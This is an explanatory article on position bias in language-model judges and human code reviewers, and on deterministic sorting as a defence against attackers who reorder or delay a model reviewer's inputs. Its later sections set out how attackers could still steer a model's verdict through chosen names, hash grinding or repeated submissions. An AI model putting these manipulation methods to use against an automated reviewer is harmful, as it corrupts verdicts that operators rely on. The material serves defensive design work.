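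Reviewers often read more than two items, but fewer experiments cover longer lists. Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three answers from MTBench, in three orders, and asked for the best one. GPT-4o picked the same answer in all three orders 68% of the time, down from 76% for pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Part of the decline is expected, because a judge must give the same verdict three times to count as consistent on a list but only twice on a pair.

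Li and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the orders two at a time. They gave JEV 100 prompts with four candidate answers and rotated the candidates through every position. Any two rotations produced different choices 7.3% of the time on average. When they repeated the original order four days later, JEV's choice changed on only 1 of the 100 prompts. The difference between 7.3% and 1% is a good estimate of how much disagreement the rotation itself added. JEV chose the same candidate in all four rotations on 87 prompts, and at least one rotation changed the winner on the other 13. Those 13 matter most if someone can choose among the orders, because they need only one favourable order.

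### Legal arguments and criminal evidence

Reviewers often judge arguments or evidence about a single question rather than competing answers. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how models judge such arguments, using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose cases in which at least one of the original judges had dissented, so that either outcome was defensible. Other models wrote arguments for the two parties. A model acting as judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and named the winner. A follow-up test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

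Reversing the order changed the winner in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials across 20 configurations, most of them 2025 models with different reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 14% or 17% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% or 18%. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, above the 50% or so expected from random choice. But it chose the first party in 51.3% of trials, so checking only for an overall preference for the first or second party would not have revealed the problem. Seven of the 20 configurations had such a preference according to the reported significance tests, two for the first party and five for the second.

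The study's control for random variation is weaker than repeated runs with the arguments in the same order. Suttle and Lillis ran each case without any arguments and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget did so in 92% of runs. At that rate, two runs on an identical prompt would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, depending on how the less common answers are spread across the cases, so the model's 11.2% disagreement after reversal could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget gave its most common answer in 97% of runs, which implies disagreement of only 3% to 6%. Its 18.1% disagreement after reversal is hard to explain without an effect of order, unless adding the arguments made its decisions much less stable.

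In their study of Polish criminal cases, Bessis and colleagues handled noise by averaging ratings of guilt over many independent runs (720 per model) rather than counting flips. The scale went from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The table shows the mean ratings when the model or person gave only one rating, at the end. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same cases.

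| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, which is a recency effect. Asking for a provisional rating halfway through widened the differences to 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 0.60 for GPT-5.2 and 1.77 for people. The pattern was almost the same when the researchers reduced the randomness of the models' output. An average shift of a quarter of a point would change few verdicts in clear cases, but it could change the verdict in a case close to the operator's threshold for guilt.

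### The order of the grading scale

Order can affect a verdict even when the reviewer reads only one item. Many operators give the reviewer a rubric, a list of possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated such a rubric as a multiple-choice question and changed the order of its options. For a five-point scale, they used ten orders in which each score appeared twice in each position. A reviewer influenced only by the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

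One study tested six open models from 2025 and 2026 on four datasets. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even, choosing the first 20.3% of the time and the last 21.1%. The prompts were identical, so the difference in direction must come from the models.

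For five of the six models, bias was lowest on a scale of three or five points and higher on scales of two or nine. When a judge scored several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, in one prompt, the position of a criterion also affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Small changes in scores can change which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, first with the rubric in its usual order and then with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This compares one order with an average of ten, so it isn't a flip rate in the usual sense. Some of the changes may also come from ties. A single order with randomness switched off gives whole-number scores, so several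 answers can easily tie, and averaging separates them. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

An attacker who submits items can't normally reorder the rubric. But the results mean that even if an operator sorts the submissions, the rubric's order can still affect the model's judgments.

### Finding faults in code

The largest effects come from a task with long lists and one correct item, which is to find the method (a named block of code) that caused a program to fail a test. In *Order Matters!* (2024), Rafi, Chen and colleagues gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the failing test, the error report and a list of the methods that ran during the test, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods. They used 501 faults from Java projects and 207 from Python projects.

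GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty method as the top suspect for 57.4% of the Java faults when that method came first in the list, but for only 19.4% when the list was reversed and it came last. In the Python projects, the share fell from about 33% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar decline. Repeated runs varied little, so chance doesn't explain a drop this large.

Most of the advantage came from having the faulty method at the very top of the list. A moderate shuffle, which left most pairs of methods in their original order, cut the Java result from 57.4% to 26.1%. Reversing the list completely lowered it by only another 7 points. The 38-point difference is the gap between the best and worst possible orders, and someone who sorted the methods without knowing which was faulty would seldom produce either.

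To check whether the models simply remembered these well-known faults from their training data, Rafi and colleagues renamed the methods and retested GPT-4o mini, with the list divided into batches of up to 50. Order still affected the results. The model found 50.5% of the faults when the faulty method came first and 30.3% when it came last.

Smaller batches appeared to solve the problem. The model ranked one batch at a time, and each new prompt included the ranking so far for the model to update. The table shows how often the model's final ranking put the faulty Java method first.

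| Methods per batch | Faulty method first in the list | Faulty method last in the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 33.9% | 21.6 points |
| 30 | 52.1% | 34.9% | 17.2 points |
| 20 | 49.3% | 37.1% | 12.2 points |
| 10 | 43.3% | 42.1% | 1.2 points |

Reducing the batch size from 50 to 10 narrowed the gap between the best and worst orders, raising the result for the worst by 8 points and lowering the result for the best by 12. Small batches give an operator who doesn't know where the fault is more predictable results, but little or no gain in accuracy.

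The model may also have remained biased within each batch. Among the 157 Java faults with the shortest prompts, which averaged six methods, reversing the list to put the faulty method last reduced the success rate from 79% to 44%, a loss of 55 faults. Most of these lists would fit into a single batch of ten, so batching shouldn't have changed their results much. Yet across all 501 faults, the two orders differed by only 6 faults at that batch size, so the model must have done better on the longer lists when the faulty method came last.

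A likely reason is that the last batch comes just before the final ranking, which gives its methods a late chance to overtake earlier suspects. The advantage for early methods within a batch would then have offset the advantage for later batches. With a different model or batch size, the two could fail to cancel out, so the near-zero gap is weaker evidence for small batches than it appears.

### Close calls and clear answers

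Other experiments find almost no effect of order. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the meaning of a word in a sentence from a list of dictionary senses, such as "bank" as a riverside or an institution. The best models scored around 95%, and the scores of five leading configurations barely changed when the researchers randomised the order of the senses. Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, but a model that is right 95% of the time in both orders can give different answers on at most 10% of the questions. Order mattered more for earlier models on the same task. Philippov and colleagues mention a 2025 study of GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which found that the order of the definitions biased the models' answers.

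Simple classification gives a similar result. In *Maya a1* (2026), the open model gemma4-31b sorted short texts by sentiment, computer hardware by type and support tickets by category. Rotating the options changed its answers on only 3 of 246 items. On the hardware items, rotation changed 2.4% of gemma4-31b's answers and 31.7% of Laya's. Whether an answer is clear therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

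These findings fit an explanation from *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), which proposes that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right and also prefers certain positions. Position therefore determines the answer when the top choices are nearly tied, but not when the model strongly prefers one option. The researchers tested this by removing all but the two or three options the model ranked highest, and took the results as further evidence of positional bias.

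JEV behaves as this explanation predicts. Li and colleagues grouped its verdicts on pairs by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 46% of verdicts when that probability was below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 when it was 0.9 or more. For GPT-6 Astra, swapping changed no verdicts at 0.9 or above. An operator could use these probabilities to send doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model.

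The method would miss many of the flips by other judges. These models give their confidence as a number in their reply, and that number was 0.9 or more in 70% of the flips by Qwen3.5 27B, 64% of those by Gemini 3 Flash and 52% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. High confidence is evidence of a stable verdict only if the operator has checked that the two go together for the model in use.

The number of items has a less certain effect than the difficulty of the choice. Position can matter more in longer lists, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency halved when it judged three answers instead of two. But the fault-finding experiment produced a 35-point loss on lists of only about six methods, while leading models had almost no trouble with dictionary entries that had several senses.

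### Whether longer reasoning helps

Operators can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports the most favourable results for longer reasoning. It tests models from 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in five languages. Larger models were more robust, and simply telling a model to reason step by step consistently reduced position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost immune with its thinking mode on.

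The legal experiment had the opposite result. Suttle and Lillis tested ten pairs of configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned. In seven pairs, the version that reasoned more changed its decision more often after the parties swapped places. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 24.1% of trials, compared with 16.4% for its ordinary chat model. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no difference. Extra reasoning reduced the changes only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano, though the drop for GPT-5-nano was large, from 57.8% to 31.0%. Most of the other differences were small enough that they could be random variation.

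Xu and colleagues found no steady trend with reasoning effort either. They measured how far GPT-OSS-20B's choices on a set of stories departed from an even spread across positions, using a statistic that increases with the strength of the bias. The statistic fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. Telling judges to check the rubric step by step reduced the average strength of the position preference across the judges tested by only 8%.

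The type of question may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions and questions about documents, where a model that works through the problem can reach the same correct answer from either order. The appeals had no agreed answer, so a longer analysis could as easily build on whichever argument came first as correct for the order. Long reasoning isn't necessary for stability either, since GPT-6 Astra had the lowest flip rates in Li and colleagues' comparison at low reasoning effort.

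## What happens in review tools and agent software that already fix an order

In code review, programmers check each other's changes before they become part of a program. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which lists every affected file. GitHub and Gerrit, a similar tool, sort these files alphabetically by path, so org/Controller.java always comes before org/Model.java. Programmers have used this deterministic sorting every day for years.

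Most research on this order concerns human reviewers. It can still show what a fixed order does to an existing position bias, because that effect doesn't depend on why the reviewer neglects certain positions. It can't show which position a language model favours or how strongly, and Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that many models have biases opposite to people's.

### Comments on earlier and later files

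In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) counted the comments on each file in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of these, about an eighth, had any comments from people, so the result rests on that subset. Files near the top of the list received more comments. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that comments always decrease down the list. For comments on the first version of each change, it was −0.152.

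File names can be related to content, which could produce this pattern even if position had no effect. Test files, for example, attract fewer comments and tend to come late in alphabetical order. Fregnan and colleagues therefore adjusted for test files, the number of lines added and deleted, and the number of people commenting. Their estimates imply that the last of ten files still had about 27% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) estimates that the number of comments falls by around 16% per file, which would leave the fifth file with half as many as the first.

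One likely reason is that many reviewers start at the top. Bacchelli (2022) cites a 2017 study in which reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves went to the next file in the list.

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a weaker version of the same pattern at a software company. They collected 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool, and analysed the 9,475 that had several changed files and at least one comment on them. The correlation was −0.121. They also scored each review as 1 divided by the position of the first file with a comment, so a review scores 0.25 if that file is fourth. The average was 0.54 in alphabetical order, compared with an expected 0.49 in random order. This analysis didn't adjust for what the files contained,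 so it is weaker evidence that position caused the pattern.

### An experiment with two planted defects

The number of comments only roughly indicates whether reviewers find defects, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files. Two of the files each contained a defect, which the researchers did not mention. The Corner Case defect denied a discount to customers at one membership level, contrary to the documentation. The Missing Break defect left out a "break" statement, so the program miscalculated the cost of shipping to the UK.

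The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One group had the Corner Case file first and the Missing Break file last, and the other had the reverse. The researchers moved the files by renaming them, which anyone who submits code can also do.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner Case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
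| Missing Break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The 25-point difference for the Corner Case defect is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds. The odds are the number of participants who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, or 34/22 = 1.55 in first place and 18/32 = 0.56 in last place. The share of participants who found the defect fell by less, about 41%.

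Detection of the Missing Break defect was 9 points lower in last place, but an experiment of this size can't distinguish a difference that small from chance. The data therefore don't support the abstract's firm conclusion that position did not affect participants for this defect.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. Finding the Corner Case defect means comparing the code with its documentation, whereas an experienced programmer may recognise a missing "break" at a glance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Even so, 73% of them thought the file's position had not affected whether they found the Corner Case defect.

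Fading attention and limited working memory are plausible causes of the bias in people, but a model's bias has other causes, so the difference between the two defects may not hold for models. The effect was also larger than in people when Rafi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to find faulty code.

### How often reviewers leave alphabetical order

People don't have to follow the list. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) used comment times to reconstruct the order people followed in 23,241 reviews from 100 Java and Python projects. In 10,377 of those reviews (44.6%), the reviewer went back up the alphabetical list at least once to leave a comment, which the study counted as departing from alphabetical order.

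These reviewers may still have been following the list much of the time. If they had commented once on each of three files in random order, they would have gone back up the list at least once in 83% of cases (five out of six). The actual figure for three files was 52%. In longer reviews, departures were more common but the overall order was closer to alphabetical, and Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the list when they have a lot to check. The method is also limited because reviewers may read the files in one order and comment on them in another.

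Non-alphabetical reviews covered slightly more of the changed files, 42.1% compared with 39.0%. This doesn't show that leaving alphabetical order makes reviewers more thorough, because a reviewer who comments on more files also has more chances to comment out of order.

When a model reviewer opens files with a tool, sorting the list of names doesn't fix the order in which the files' contents enter the prompt, because the model can choose where to start. It has no such choice when it receives every file in one prompt.

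### File position and later bug fixes

If reviewers neglect later files, more faults should survive in them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy tested this in *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. For each file, they checked whether the next pull request that changed it was a bug fix, judging by words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in its description. If it was, they counted the file's earlier review as having probably missed a fault.

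The share of files with a later fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Both figures are high partly because the study included only files that someone changed again. Files with a later fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others, a very small difference of 0.044 standard deviations.

Even this difference may not come from position. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. Pull requests with 20 or more files had a rate above 59% overall, which could account for about half of the rise. Size also had a much larger and less regular association with later fixes than position did. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, but 35.1% for those with ten.

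Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for a file's complexity or how often programmers changed it, both of which help predict faults. They note that shared core files, which tend to have more faults, may often have names early in the alphabet. If so, the effect of position could be larger than it appears. A later "fix" may also repair a fault that is older than the review, or not repair a fault at all. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment is that position causes reviewers to miss faults.

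### A constant bias

Alphabetical order has made position bias in code review more predictable, but hasn't removed it. Going by the experiment's results, a tool would have a detection rate of about 36% if it always put the Corner Case file last and about 61% if it always put it first. Choosing between the two positions at random would give an average of 48%. With alphabetical sorting, the rate depends on the file's name.

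The same reasoning applies to a model reviewer. Alphabetical sorting always puts security first among the four release reports, so a reviewer that underweights the first report will underweight security in every release.

A constant order makes it fairer to compare releases, since the security report has the same place in each. It doesn't ensure that security and speed receive equal weight within a release. The releases also need the same set of reports, because adding an accessibility report would move security to second place.

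Alphabetical order is only one possible rule. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered it optimal, and 63.9% were either concerned that it might make them miss bugs or unsure whether it would.

Bagirov and colleagues also sorted the IntelliJ files by number of changed lines, largest first. The average score for the first file with a comment rose from 0.54 to 0.56, even though the reviewers had used alphabetical lists when writing those comments. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Olewicki and colleagues (2024) in which 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when the tool put the files most likely to need attention at the top of the list. To use this approach with a model reviewer, the operator would have to know which position the model favours.

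### Call order and completion order in agent software

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a search engine or a test runner. The model may call several tools in one turn, and the agent framework, the software that connects the model to the tools, often runs them at the same time. The framework then adds the results to the next prompt, either in the order the model called the tools (call order) or in the order the tools finished (completion order).

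Suppose the release reviewer requests its four reports in the order shown below.

| Report | Time to produce | Place in call order | Place in completion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| Tests | 25 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| Speed | 10 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| Support | 2 seconds | 4 | 1 |

If reports are listed in the order their tests finish, someone who slows the speed test to 60 seconds moves the speed report from second place to last. Listing them in the order the tests were called keeps every report in its place, though the reviewer waits longer.

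Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested how LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, handles tools that have to run in sequence. The test used ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tools, with five tools that create a database, update its structure, fill it with data, build a search index and open the database to live traffic. Real models chose the calls, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and running times.

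Models requested several tools at once in 33 turns, and ToolNode returned the messages in call order every time. But in 24 of those turns, the tools' effects happened in a different order, because ToolNode starts all the calls together and the fastest tool finishes first. The test system even sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. When every tool took the same time, the effects stayed in order.

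The problem also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini accounted for 30 of the 33 turns and Llama 3.2 for the other three. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time, so it never had the problem.

Returning results in call order therefore fixes each result's position but not necessarily its content. If the automated tests change a database that the speed test also uses, a delay to one can alter the other's results. The messages would still be in the expected order, so a check of the order would miss the problem. Khan prevented it by running the calls one after another, which left no effects out of order in the 33 turns. As of May 2026, the *Tool Executors* documentation for Strands Agents, another framework, also recommended sequential execution when one tool depends on another's effects. Sequential execution is slower because the waiting times add up.

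The model sets the order of tool calls, so that order of calls also differs from the canonical order. A reviewer might call the security scan first on one run and last on the next, so the software still has to sort the results after they arrive.

### Parallel branches and missing results

ToolNode's behaviour doesn't apply to LangGraph's parallel branches, which let developers divide a task, for example by having a separate agent write each report, and combine the outputs afterwards. As of April 2025, LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution* said that these outputs might not have a consistent order. Developers who needed one had to add deterministic sorting themselves by storing each output with a value to sort by. The JavaScript version of the guide had a similar method under the heading "Stable Sorting", in which each branch labels its output with a key and a later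 step combines the outputs.

A post on LangChain's forum, *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, describes an ordering failure in an application with several agents. The model requested tools A and B. B finished first, so LangGraph added its result to the message history, followed by another agent's message and then A's result. OpenAI's interface rejected the history because tool results have to come directly after the calls that requested them. This is one user's account, but it shows that call order isn't guaranteed throughout a LangGraph application. The error made the problem visible, but if the software had copied the results into a prompt as ordinary text, the model would have accepted them in either order.

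Timing can also make results disappear. In Letta, a framework that lets agents share memory, Khan asked four agents to each add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, the agents overwrote 18 of the 24 additions. Sorting can't restore a missing report, so software that collects reports in parallel also has to check that it has all of them before it builds the prompt.

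## What deterministic sorting guarantees, and which sort keys an attacker can still influence

Deterministic sorting prevents an attacker from changing a prompt by delaying its inputs. The software has to sort before the model reads anything, and by a key that does not depend on when the items arrive. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect every expected item and close the set.
2. Put each item into a standard form, without arrival times or other traces of when it came in.
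3. Compute each item's sort key.
4. Sort by the key, and break ties by a rule that ignores arrival, such as comparing the full text of the items.
5. Build the prompt from the sorted list, always with the same template.

Closing the set is difficult because most software eventually stops waiting for a slow tool. Moafi and Vashagh's description of the attack includes this limit as D, the longest delay the software allows before it treats a call as failed. An attacker who delays the security report beyond D removes it from the set, and sorting can't restore it. It's safer to withhold the verdict until the report arrives.

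The standard form matters because small differences in text can change a sort. Many programs put capital letters before lower-case ones and "10-tests" before "2-tests", and a computer can store "é" as one character or as two. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes a lottery that strangers must be able to recompute exactly, and strongly recommends using numbers rather than text as input. If text must be used, Eastlake would remove all spaces, punctuation and accents and capitalise every letter.

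Such heavy cleaning would ruin many reports, so the software can compute the key from a cleaned copy and put the original in the prompt. Two different items may then have the same key, so the tie-break should compare the original texts.

### The guarantee and its proof

Sorting the items before the model reads them gives its output the same distribution under every arrival order, provided that two conditions hold. Neither the set of items nor their sort keys can depend on arrival order, and different items must have different keys, counting the tie-break as part of the key.

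There is only one way to arrange n different keys from lowest to highest, so sorting produces the same list for every π. The template turns this list into a prompt p(S), which therefore doesn't depend on π either. A model with fixed weights and settings gives each verdict y a probability P(y | p(S)) that depends only on the prompt, so that probability is also the same for every π. This also holds when items have identical text, since swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged.

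The release reviewer gets the same prompt for all 24 arrival orders. An attacker who controls only arrival times therefore has zero steering effect, whatever position bias the model has.

A model's verdict can vary between runs even when the distribution of verdicts stays the same. When Moafi and Vashagh repeated one order, two runs gave different decisions 7% to 27% of the time, depending on the model.

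The proof also assumes that the model reads all the items in one fresh call. Some agents read each result as it arrives and record a provisional decision after each one. Those decisions stay in the context and reflect the arrival order, so sorting the results afterwards does not remove that order's influence.

### Canonicalisation in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call this technique canonicalisation. In *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) describe its general form, which groups all the versions of an input that should count as equivalent, such as the 24 orders of four reports, and chooses one version to represent the group. If a function c converts every version to the chosen one, then for any function f, f(c(x)) is the same for every version x in the group. The method works without redesigning or retraining the model,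 so an operator can use it with a closed commercial model.

In *Janossy Pooling*, Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) present sorting as a cheap substitute for running a function on every order and averaging the results:

f̄(S) = (1/n!) × Σ f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)), summed over all orders π

Averaging over every input order requires one run per order, while sorting requires only one run. Both make the result independent of the input order, but only averaging cancels position bias, because it puts each item in every position equally often. Sorting leaves the bias intact and always gives the advantage to the same item.

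Ties need more care if the reviewer returns a score for each item. The system then has to be equivariant, meaning that if the items swap places, their scores swap with them. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) explains that no canonicalisation function can be fully equivariant for symmetric inputs, such as a list with two identical items.

Suppose two people submit the same answer, and the reviewer gives 8 to the copy it reads first and 7 to the other. Nothing in the text determines who should get the 8. If the software breaks the tie by arrival order, the faster sender gets it, even though the prompt is the same either way. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) handles ties by averaging over all the orders that satisfy the sorting rule. It's simpler to merge identical submissions before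 the review and give both senders the same score.

A canonical order can also change abruptly after a small edit. If the support report's author changes its title from "Support" to "Customer support", alphabetical sorting moves it from third place to first and pushes security and speed down a place each. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that, for lists of two or more points with at least two coordinates each, every rule for choosing a canonical order has places where a tiny change in a point changes the result abruptly.

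Text has no continuous coordinates, so the theorem applies to reports only by analogy. It also covers only ordering rules based on the points themselves. If the operator gives each report a number in advance and sorts by that number, edits to a report's text don't change the order.

### What a fixed order leaves open

Sorting makes the system's verdict independent of the order in which inputs arrive, but the model still has a position bias, as human reviewers do when they read files listed alphabetically. The system can therefore return the same wrong verdict for every input order.

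An arbitrary sorting rule can also suit the task badly, and even a rule that sounds sensible can do worse than random order. Murphy and colleagues cite research by Moore and Neville (2017) in which ordering the nodes of a network by a measure of importance gave lower classification accuracy than ordering them at random. The models in that research learned from the ordered data, whereas a model reviewer is usually already trained, so the result may not carry over directly.

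If the sort key is unrelated to which answer is right, as with a hash that nobody has manipulated, a sorted reviewer's accuracy over many cases should be about the average across all orders. An attacker who can choose a bad order for each case could push accuracy much lower. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for models that choose from a list of options. With 151 options, the share of questions that OpenAI's Decisions API answered correctly in every tested order was 44.2% of its average accuracy. Sorting can prevent an attacker from causing this loss, but it can't raise the average.

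The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can influence the content of an item, the number of items or the sort key. Someone who writes a misleading report or hides an instruction in it doesn't need a particular order. Adding items changes the prompt and may move all the others to new positions. The risk from the sort key depends on which key the operator chooses.

| Sort key | Can a delay change the prompt? | What an attacker can still do |
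|---|---|---|
| Submission time | Yes | Submit earlier or later, or slow down other people |
| Name chosen by the author | No | Pick a name that sorts into the favoured place |
| Hash of the content | No | Reword the item until its hash is favourable |
| Hash of the content and a secret | No | Submit several versions, or learn from earlier rounds |
| Number issued on arrival | Yes | The same as with submission time |
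| Number assigned independently of arrival | No | Put pressure on whoever assigns the numbers |

### Submission times and chosen names

Blockchains offer practical experience with ordering rules, because the order of transactions can be worth money. On Ethereum, computers called nodes collect transactions into blocks, and a trader can profit by getting a transaction placed just before or after someone else's. *Transaction ordering*, an Ethereum note on how to arrange a block, describes what happened when developers changed the rule for transactions that offered the same price.

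Geth, a program for running a node, originally put these transactions in random order. This encouraged traders to send many at once, since each gave them another chance at a good position. The developers switched to the order in which a node first received the transactions, so that each trader needed to send only one. But this rewarded speed, which encouraged traders to run large numbers of nodes that connected widely, passed on only their owner's transactions and did nothing else for the network.

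Submission time is a poor sort key for a model reviewer's input, even if the software records it accurately. It depends on when each submission arrives, so the guarantee of deterministic sorting doesn't apply.

A name chosen by the author satisfies the conditions of the proof, but it gives an attacker direct control over where their report appears. They can start the name with a digit or punctuation mark to place the report first, or with "zz" to place it last. An operator that expects a known set of reports can sort by its own labels instead of the authors' titles. The support team then can't move its report by renaming it, as long as the software also checks who sent each report.

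### Searching for a favourable hash

A hash function such as SHA-256 in effect turns text into a very large number, and changing one character of the text produces an unrelated number. Sorting by this number appears to shuffle the items fairly without a random draw, but anyone can compute the hash before submitting. An attacker can therefore write many versions of an item and submit only the one with the lowest hash.

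Suppose the attacker writes k versions and competes against n − 1 other items whose hashes are unknown. If hashes behave like independent random numbers, each of the k + n − 1 texts is equally likely to have the lowest one. The attacker's item comes first whenever that text is one of the k versions, so the probability is:

k / (k + n − 1)

The figures below illustrate the formula for a final list of ten items, and are not measurements.

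| Versions tried | Chance of first place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 91 | 91% |
| 891 | 99% |

A laptop can compute 891 hashes of short texts in well under a second. Writing the versions is also easy, because a report with 20 places where either of two words would do has 2^20 versions, or more than a million. Removing extra spaces before hashing stops an attacker from changing the hash by adding spaces, but not by rewording. If last place has the advantage, the attacker submits the version with the highest hash, and the chances are the same.

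An attacker who knows the other items can do better by trying variations until one has a lower hash than all of them. If the lowest competing hash is a tenth of the way up the range, this takes ten attempts on average. An attacker can also aim for a place in the middle. Ethereum estimates that a trader who wants the 127th place in a block of 256 would need about 256 attempts. A rival would need about 512 to get ahead of that transaction, and a third trader about 1,024.

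Developers on Cardano, another blockchain, treat the problem as a known class of vulnerability. Cardano's *Hash Grinding on Ordering* warns against basing any order that matters for security on a hash of data the author can influence. It cites Fortuna, a digital token whose whole mechanism depends on searching for suitable hashes, as evidence that such a search takes little computation.

An attacker who openly submits many copies has the same probability of getting one placed first as an attacker who searches in private. If the attacker submits k items and other people submit n − 1, any fair draw puts one of the attacker's items first with probability k / (k + n − 1).

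However, an operator can see the extra submissions and allow only one per sender. That limit doesn't stop an attacker from searching privately for a favorable hash and then sending a single, ordinary-looking submission. Exact copies gain nothing under a content hash, because they all have the same hash. Under random order, each copy gets another chance at a favorable position, unless the software merges duplicates first.

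### Secret keys and assigned numbers

A keyed hash is computed from the text and a secret. Without the secret, an attacker can't tell which version of an item will come first. One submission among ten therefore has a 10% chance of being sorted first, no matter how many drafts its author wrote.

The attacker may still find a version that sorts first if the secret stays the same and the review shows the order of the items. They can submit a slightly different version in each round and later reuse one that came first. After 20 rounds against the same nine competitors, the chance that at least one version has come first is 20/29, or 69%. With an unkeyed hash, an attacker would have the same chance after testing 20 versions privately, but here they have to make 20 real submissions, which an operator can limit or notice.

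Sorting by a hash of the sender's account number instead of the text removes the benefit of rewording. Attackers may then open more accounts until one gets a favorable position. Ethereum's developers had a similar concern and wanted a scheme that wouldn't encourage traders to prepare many accounts for later use. The method therefore depends on how well the operator can check that each person has only one account.

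A secret protects against outsiders but not against the operator, who could try several secrets and keep the one that gives the preferred order. A commit-reveal scheme, which Cardano recommends as a source of randomness, would help here. The operator publishes a hash of the secret before submissions open, then reveals the secret after the review. Anyone can then check the secret against the hash and recompute the order. The operator needs a new secret for the next round because the old one is public.

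Authors can't manipulate sort numbers that the system assigns, as long as those numbers don't depend on arrival order. *txgraph* (sipa, 2025) reported a leak of arrival order in Bitcoin Core, the main software for running a Bitcoin node. The program broke ties between groups of transactions using numbers it had assigned predictably, so the resulting order could reveal which group had come in first. The proposed fix was to hash the numbers with a fixed random key before comparing them.

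That fix suits Bitcoin, where the aim is to hide the order of arrival, but it would not be enough for a model reviewer. If a delay changes the security report's number from 1 to 4, the hashed number changes too, and the report may move. An attacker can't predict the new position, but doesn't need to if the goal is only to disturb the verdict.

If the set of reports is known in advance, the operator can set their sort numbers in the configuration, such as 1 for security and 2 for tests, so the order doesn't depend on when the reports arrive. In an open call, the submissions aren't known in advance, so the operator can assign the numbers by lot after the call closes.

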